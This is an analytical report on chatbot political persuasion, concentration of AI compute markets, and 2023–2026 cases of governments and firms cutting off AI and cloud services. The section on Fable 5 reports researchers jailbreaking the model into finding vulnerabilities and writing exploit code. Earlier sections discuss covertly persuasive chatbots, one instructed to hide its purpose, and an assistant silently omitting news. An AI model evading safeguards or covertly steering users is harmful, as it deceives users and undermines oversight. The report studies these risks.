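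In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters whom one American campaign targeted in 2026 replied to its chatbots. Even if each voter who replied had moved by 13 points, the average among all the targeted voters would have changed by only about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated advertising in the midterm elections, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. The polling comparison is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do.

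A company that already runs a popular assistant does not have this problem, because its users open the assistant every day and e is high from the start. But they open it for other purposes, so an argument they didn't ask for puts them on their guard unless it is subtle enough to go unnoticed, as in the eight-week trial.

### One broadcast and millions of conversations

The results of these studies are all in "points", but the points measure different things.

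| Study | Exposure | What changed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTV, 1999 | A national channel that most people could receive | Votes for the government's party | −8.9 points |
| Covert chatbot | Eight weeks of ordinary use | Answers to a yes-or-no policy question | 1 point |
| Open chatbot, same trial | One conversation | Answers to the same question | 21 points |
| AI against human experts | One conversation of about 14 minutes | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | About 13 points at once, 1.9 after months |

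The NTV figure covers everyone in an area, including people who never watched. It therefore includes any effect of viewers talking to their neighbours or of people knowing that others had seen the same programme. The chatbot trials treat individuals rather than whole towns, so they measure little beyond private persuasion. If NTV influenced voters partly by making opinions common knowledge, the trials would miss any similar effect of chatbots.

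A chatbot probably does much less than television to help people coordinate protests. Someone who reads about a scandal in a private chat can't assume that others have seen it too, so the answer gives her little reason to expect a crowd at a protest.

Answers also differ from one user to the next. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit in which 167 people in five American states put the same election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Turning on the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user, changed the political slant of its answers by more than the slant normally varies when the same question is asked twice. The change leaned slightly towards the user's own party, but that lean could have been due to chance. Differences this small would hardly matter for persuasion,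 but they mean a user can't be sure that anyone else got the same answer.

A chatbot's answer can become common knowledge through channels other than the private chat. On some social networks, users call a chatbot into a public argument, and everyone in the thread can read its reply. People can also post screenshots of an answer or learn from the news what an assistant says.

This difference may help a ruler who wants to prevent protest. When captured television ignored a scandal, its whole audience could see the omission, and in Peru the bribed channels gave in once so many people had seen the tape elsewhere. An AI assistant could leave the same scandal out of millions of answers without any user seeing that it was missing from other people's answers too.

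How easily people can switch matters for both television and chatbots. Globovisión limited what Chávez gained by closing RCTV, but only where its signal reached, and viewers knew what they had lost. Most people with an internet connection can use a rival assistant, but someone who uses an assistant mainly for work may have no reason to compare its political answers with another's. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A model's refusal to argue for a position would be easier to notice than a slanted answer, and another model could make the missing case if it were about as persuasive.

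Warning people that a chatbot is biased makes it less persuasive, but it can still persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and warned some of them that it was biased against their party. The warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent and led people to argue back more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, in which a notice that left out the chatbot's instructions made no meaningful difference. Persuasion fell when the notice also quoted the instructions, including the order to conceal the chatbot's purpose. General labels may therefore do little for users of a captured service, while a leak of its instructions could do real damage to whoever wrote them.

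### An assistant that a whole country uses

None of the chatbot trials tested the effect of leaving news out, which was much of what Montesinos paid Peru's television owners to do. A chatbot could do the same by describing a minister's career without mentioning a corruption case against the minister. This wouldn't require persuading users of anything, so the weak result for covert argument doesn't show that covert omission would also be weak. The Beijing trial suggests that people seldom look for political news they are not used to reading.

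The trials also asked about policies on which people already had opinions. Voters know much less about a new party or an unfamiliar candidate, and NTV's large effect in 1999 involved a party only a few months old. A slanted assistant might matter most in such cases, or when people ask practical questions, such as whether a protest is legal.

Nobody knows whether the effect would keep building after eight weeks, so the 1 point can't simply be multiplied by the six or seven such periods in a year to predict a shift of 6 or 7 points. In Venezuela the gap between places with and without opposition television shrank over the years. But Venezuelans knew what had happened to RCTV, and users who don't know that someone has changed their assistant wouldn't know to correct for it.

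Participants in a trial also go back to friends, newspapers and rival services that nobody has altered. If a whole country used the captured assistant, those friends would have received the same slant and might repeat it. Journalists and teachers might rely on the assistant too. Its influence could therefore be larger than any trial of separate individuals would find. But with so many people using it, critics would have far more chances to detect the slant.

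Better evidence would have to come from a natural experiment like the one created by the uneven reach of NTV's transmitters. If a company changed its assistant's political answers in some regions before others, for technical reasons unrelated to politics, researchers could compare how the two groups of regions voted. They would need the company's records, because users would not know which version they had.

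## Measurements of who controls AI compute

A government or company that wanted to slant or withhold the assistant a whole country uses would have to worry about everyone able to offer a substitute. Economists often measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

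The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

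The cloud market is a good worked example. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives each provider's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group.

| Provider | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
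| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 76 | 1,342 |

Smaller providers had the other 24 per cent. Even if twelve of them had 2 per cent each, they would add only 48 points. The score is therefore roughly 1,340 to 1,390, about what seven equal providers would produce. A merger of Amazon and Microsoft would raise it by 988 points, well past the American threshold.

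### From models to minerals

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for successive steps in the AI supply chain, using data available in July 2026. In the table, high-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Source of the shares | Main weakness |
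|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | One platform on one day |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | Synergy, 2025 | Revenue stands in for installed machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research, 2025 | Analysts' estimates, which move each quarter |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | TrendForce, 2025 | An estimate of one company's share |
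| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | ASML is the only maker | The score follows from a narrow definition of the market |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | US Geological Survey, 2025 | Counts countries, not companies |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on models and cloud services, the least concentrated markets, while the worst bottlenecks are further up the supply chain.

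The score for models is the least reliable. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. People who use ChatGPT on their phones don't go through OpenRouter, and developers who choose it probably want to be able to switch models easily. Use among the general public may therefore be much more concentrated than the score of 1,150 implies.

Revenue is also a rough measure of AI compute. Only around a third of cloud spending goes on AI-specific services, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Revenue figures also exclude machines that companies keep for their own use. Meta owns many accelerators but has no cloud business, so it doesn't appear among Synergy's providers.

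Further upstream, the index often adds little information beyond the largest supplier's share. Packaging scores 8,100, which is the square of the largest supplier's 90 per cent share. Akimitsu gives no score for accelerators because he found only the leading firm's share, but that share, about 86 per cent, means a score of at least 7,396. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, puts Nvidia at 83 per cent of sales by value in early 2026.

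The rise from 1,150 to nearly 10,000 also partly reflects a change in what Akimitsu counts as a supplier. Akimitsu counts each company separately for models, cloud and chips, but counts China as one supplier of gallium, however many Chinese companies produce the metal.

### Counting countries instead of companies

Frontier models also look concentrated when grouped by country, because nearly all of their many developers are American or Chinese. Akimitsu calculated shares from the number of models each developer released, using a database of frontier models. By developer, the score for 2025 was about 490, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. By country, the score for 2026 was 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

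The 2026 score covers only the 23 models released by July, so the 2025 figures are firmer. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in 2025 and American ones released 68, and those two shares alone contribute about 4,040 points. In both years' scores, a model that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one, but usage on OpenRouter gives a similar result. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of that usage in July 2026 and American developers for 33 per cent, or roughly 5,400 points.

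Grouping suppliers by country changes the cloud market's concentration score just as much. Seven of the eight providers in Synergy's list are American, with 72 per cent of the market between them. Counting them as one supplier beside Alibaba raises the score from 1,342 to 5,200. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with a bloc they call the G7+. They rate the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud, China as dominant in critical minerals and ahead in energy, and the two as level in models.

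These country scores may matter more than the company scores to a state that wants to capture AI services. In Besley and Prat's model of bribery, a government has to pay each television channel separately, so silencing them all gets more expensive with each extra channel. But passing a law takes about as much effort whether it binds one cloud provider or seven. A market can therefore have enough competitors to meet antitrust standards even though a single legislature could bind them all.

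This works only if the government has the legal power to give the order and the companies obey it. Any one of the seven companies could challenge an order in court or make it public, which might protect the other six. Having more companies still makes capture harder, but for a different reason than in Besley and Prat's model.

Counting models by their developer's country may also miss who controls them in use. When an American cloud provider runs a Chinese open-weight model, the Chinese government may have influenced the model's training, but it can't order the provider to switch the model off or hand over users' questions. The American government might be able to do both. Much of the 66 per cent on OpenRouter could therefore be Chinese in origin but subject to another country's orders.

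### Cheap inputs that are hard to replace

Losing its gallium supply would hurt a chipmaker more than a price rise would, according to Akimitsu's argument about cost shares. Gallium's tiny share of the cost also helps the chipmaker after a cut-off. If gallium makes up one-thousandth of a chip's cost, paying fifty times the usual price adds only about 5 per cent to that cost, so the chipmaker can afford to pay smugglers or help finance a new plant. The harm from a cut-off therefore depends on how soon someone else could start producing gallium.

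Other countries could probably reduce China's 99 per cent share of gallium production in a matter of years by adding recovery equipment to existing refineries. Producers recover gallium while refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the current gallium output. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, so China has its share because it built and kept the equipment.

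The supply of high-bandwidth memory is less than half as concentrated as gallium's, measured by HHI, but the memory seems harder to replace. The research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's usable memory in 2026 at 73 times that of Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of this memory. A complete cut-off therefore needs both countries to cooperate, but it would leave a buyer with almost no other supplier.

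Electricity is a partial exception to the argument about price. Akimitsu notes that it is a model's largest operating cost, so a higher price has some effect. But hardware costs far more over a data centre's life, and getting a grid connection at all is a more serious obstacle than the price of electricity.

### Who owns the installed chips

Epoch AI has estimated who owns the world's AI chips. It converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision calculation common in AI, by that of Nvidia's H100. On this measure, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese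 companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

Epoch's estimates give Google 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft 3.5 million and Amazon 2.5 million, or about 55 per cent of the total together. Stead and Hobbs give a higher figure, writing that these three companies alone control over two-thirds of AI compute. Their claim could come from an earlier Epoch AI post, which gave about two-thirds as the share of all five companies, or from figures for the cloud market, which measure revenue rather than chips. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the same three companies took 67 per cent of cloud spending, although the individual shares in the article add up to 63 per cent.

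The division between companies is less certain than the total. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. Most of Google's compute consists of its own chips, known as TPUs. TelecomTV reports that Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, so its share may be shrinking.

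The figures also go out of date quickly. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch's research, reports that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Chips sold during that year therefore made up more than 60 per cent of the total.

In the same article, shares of AI compute depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Peak speed is a poor guide to how well a chip can serve a model, because serving also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch's newer index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when AI agents work with long texts. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50 per cent of the world's peak speed but 73 per cent of its capacity for this kind of work. The index is theoretical, and in a check with one model, a leading Blackwell system produced only about half the predicted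 output. Still, the companies best able to train the next model may not be the ones best able to run an assistant for millions of people.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, mostly from satellite images. They used the size and number of the cooling units to calculate how much heat each building could shed, and from that how much power its computers could use. Moving fans and a cloud of water vapour helped them tell which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

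Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Horinger site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The paper projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, once two more buildings are running.

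These numbers imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Epoch estimated for all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. The comparison slightly overstates the American site's relative size, because the Chinese total is almost a year older and leaves out smuggled chips. Even so, one owner and one local electricity supply can matter as much as a large country's whole stock of chips.

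Counting sites overstates China's share of AI compute. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford University study in which American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, about two-thirds of the world total, and Chinese companies run 39, around 30 per cent. Epoch estimates that China has about a twentieth of the compute.

### Owners, tenants and governments

One party may own a chip while others operate it, rent it or have legal authority over it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

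| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

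Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, though it owned very little of it. A developer that rents compute, as OpenAI does, controls what its assistant says, but its cloud provider can stop the service altogether. Someone who wanted to direct what users read would therefore try to capture the developer, but might find the cloud provider more useful for silencing the assistant.

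The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs other services, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Meta's and Google's users. Its owners could in principle turn some of it over to a developer that had lost its usual provider, if they were willing.

These arrangements can involve more parties than an owner and a renter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers, who may not know whose machines they depend on. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and lenders may hold the machines as collateral. Pledged shares helped Gazprom take over NTV, so a lender's claim is worth recording even if it gives no control in normal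 times.

Revenue figures don't clearly separate these roles. Synergy now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest cloud providers (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), although Anthropic rents most of its machines. The same chips may bring in revenue twice, once when Anthropic pays Amazon to use them and again when customers pay Anthropic for answers.

Legal authority over AI compute depends on both where the company is headquartered and where the machines are. If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the American government may be able to give the company orders, while the host government controls the building, the staff and the electricity. Epoch's ownership figures don't record where the chips are, so they can't be used to estimate how much compute two governments could both try to control.

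Chinese companies that rent compute in foreign clouds can use it but don't fully control it. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, and that about 1 million of them are in foreign clouds. It expects the rented part to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Beijing can tell the Chinese tenants what to do with this compute, but the provider, or a government with authority over it, can end the rental. Renting more would give China more compute, but foreign providers and governments could cut off more of it.

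### How soon a refusal takes effect

Several of the markets with the highest HHI, a measure of market concentration, are those where a supplier's refusal to sell would take longest to affect users. If ASML stopped selling its machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have for as long as they could maintain them, and installed accelerators would keep working. A cloud provider has a much smaller market share but could shut down a developer's service within minutes.

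If a country could buy no new accelerators and a tenth of its installed ones failed each year (an illustrative rate), it would still have 73 per cent of its capacity after three years and 59 per cent after five. It would fall behind other countries much faster than its chips wore out. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's installed AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If installed capacity grew at even the slower rate, countries that could still buy chips would have almost 16 times their original capacity after three years.

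Cutting off the supply of chips would therefore damage a country's ability to train competitive models long before it stopped an existing assistant from working. The assistant might still become slow or expensive if more people used it, or if newer models needed more compute for each answer. Controlling chip exports might do a lot to help a ruler hold back a rival over several years, but it would bring few quick results.

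The harm from a refusal also depends on how fast users can switch providers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that a customer may have fitted its data, working methods, security and staff training to one provider. Seven equal providers give such a customer little protection if moving takes a year, whereas two may be enough for someone who can switch in an afternoon. Marciniak also warns that competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so changing models may not help. The article reviews other research and doesn't measure how long switching takes. Customers also need a new provider with spare accelerators, and market shares don't show whether any are free.

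None of these data sets records who could give a company a binding order, under which law, or how quickly a court could suspend the order. A minister might be able to command one provider by decree but need a judge's permission to instruct another with the same market share. Even a complete record of legal powers would leave out informal ones, just as a list of Gazprom's shareholders would not have shown Putin's takeover.

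## Cases in which governments and firms cut off or restricted AI and cloud services

Disputes since 2023 give some idea of who can order an AI company to stop serving someone and how soon users would notice, neither of which market shares show. The table lists the main cases in which a government or a company withheld a service or a material.

| Case | Who acted, and on what authority | What stopped | How long, and how it ended |
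|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, from August 2023 | China's government; export-control law | Unlicensed exports; later, all exports to the United States | Ban from December 2024, suspended for a year in November 2025; licensing stayed |
| Developers in China, July 2024 | OpenAI; its terms of service | Direct access to its models | Open-ended |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | Microsoft or the court (disputed), after US sanctions | The chief prosecutor's email account | He moved to a Swiss provider |
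| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Staff email and other office services | About a week; restored after a lawsuit |
| Israel's Unit 8200, September 2025 | Microsoft; its terms of service | Some cloud storage and AI services | Open-ended |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The defense secretary; procurement law | Use in Pentagon systems and contract work | Still in court in November 2026 |
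| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The commerce secretary; export-control law | Both models, for all users | 19 days; the government withdrew the order |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House offices; a request | General release | 13 days; public launch after further tests |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first leading AI company to run its models on the US government's classified networks. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused. That day he and President Donald Trump announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

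National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under FASCSA, a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work, but ordinary customers kept their access.

The Pentagon had other suppliers ready. Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" four days before the deadline, and Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems hours after the move against Anthropic. By 1 May eight companies had such agreements, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore had little hold-up power, because its refusal alone could not stop the Pentagon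 from using AI as it wished. But replacing Claude in working systems took longer than signing contracts. US forces were using it in operations in Iran at the time of the designation, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one of them, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The judge held that this description did not fit a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

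On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. That law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It concluded that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the exclusion. National Law Review warns that, on this reading, a software company could count as a risk just because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The dissenting judge feared that the government could now punish any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

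Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials, who argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the findings the law requires. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant one because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

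By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon got suppliers who accepted its terms, but it did not get Anthropic to accept them. The exclusion also did not ruin the company, whose reported valuation had passed $900 billion by the September ruling.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which rents Anthropic much of its compute, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them.

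The government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models kept working.

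Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence for certain dealings. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two grounds as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used that rule to restrict every foreigner in the world. It had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without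 receiving its code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Negotiations led the department to withdraw it on 30 June, which ended the shutdown before the court had ruled.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stopped the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute for government research. On 26 June the government let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure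 use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate" if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Frenkel and Swanson, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*).

Whether the danger justified the order is disputed. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The Atlantic Council cites an unnamed White House official who told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The official's account is hard to check because the government never published the order or its evidence.

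### A voluntary delay

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before release. The next day, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

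OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after Commerce Department experts had tested it further. The previous model remained available, so users did not lose access to anything they already had.

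The government had used no legal power, so there was no order to appeal. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted". An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice. The export controls on Anthropic, he writes, were an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI would have noticed them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release. The White House official's remark about Anthropic supports this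 conclusion because, if it is accurate, a company that resisted an informal request received a binding order within hours.

A normal licensing system also gives companies some protection, because they can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Officials reportedly finished the review framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a later article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. According to Tech Policy Press, officials could keep the tests secret but publish a threshold, so that developers would at least know whether the rules applied to them.

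An earlier Just Security essay predicted that courts would immediately block mandatory licensing without a basis in statute. That may be true of a formal rule, but when companies comply with a request, a court has much less to block.

Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about secret favouritism. A president could, for example, let one party's national committee use the newest models before an election and keep them from the other. The James Madison Institute, which supports free markets, warns that officials could demand concessions in return for approval and eventually use this power to restrict speech. Both warnings describe possible abuses, and neither the Fable order nor the GPT-5.6 request is known to have included a demand about a model's political answers.

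### Microsoft and its customers

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions forbid American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

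Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court, although many later reports claimed it had cut off the whole court. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect Khan, since the court may have removed his account itself to protect its other services. Either way, Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, and the court announced later that year that it would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German alternative.

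On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their email and to Teams, the meeting software. Nayara argued that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled on the dispute. European sanctions had therefore disrupted office work at an Indian company through its American supplier, although India had not agreed to the sanctions.

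In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered a review. On 25 September, seven weeks after the first article, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services under those terms but kept its other contracts with Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to store them with Amazon.

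Segal suggests that technology companies could go further and deny weaker states data, compute or models during a dispute over taxes or content rules. Microsoft had the technical means to do this in 2025, but in these cases it was responding to sanctions, a newspaper investigation and protests by its own staff, and it made no political demand.

### Refusing customers in China

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but developers there used them through intermediaries. In July 2024, after about two weeks' notice, OpenAI began to block that traffic. Chinese customers of Microsoft's cloud could still use OpenAI's models, and Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies offered help and discounts to anyone who switched to their models.

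Anthropic went further in September 2025 by refusing to serve companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities in China or another unsupported country. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the security services. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Both companies relied on their terms of service, which a foreign user has little chance of contesting. But Chinese developers could use domestic models, many of them open-weight, and those models became popular abroad too. The refusals may have helped the companies that made these models by sending them customers, though lower prices and better models probably mattered more.

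### Gallium as a bargaining chip

China began requiring export licences for gallium on 1 August 2023. Its customs data show no exports that month, partly because buyers had stocked up in July, but shipments resumed once the government had issued licences. In December 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States, a day after the US government tightened its controls on chips.

After eleven months, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 as part of a trade truce that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to in October 2025. China kept the licensing system and the prohibition on sales to military users. Under the truce, the United States also suspended a new rule that would have extended its export controls to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

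AI users had no reason to notice the ban. Global sales of AI compute kept growing quickly while it was in force, because manufacturers had stocks and many were outside the United States. No foreign company could realistically have challenged the ban in a Chinese court. China gained something to trade for American concessions and kept a licensing system that it could tighten again.

### Changing what a model says

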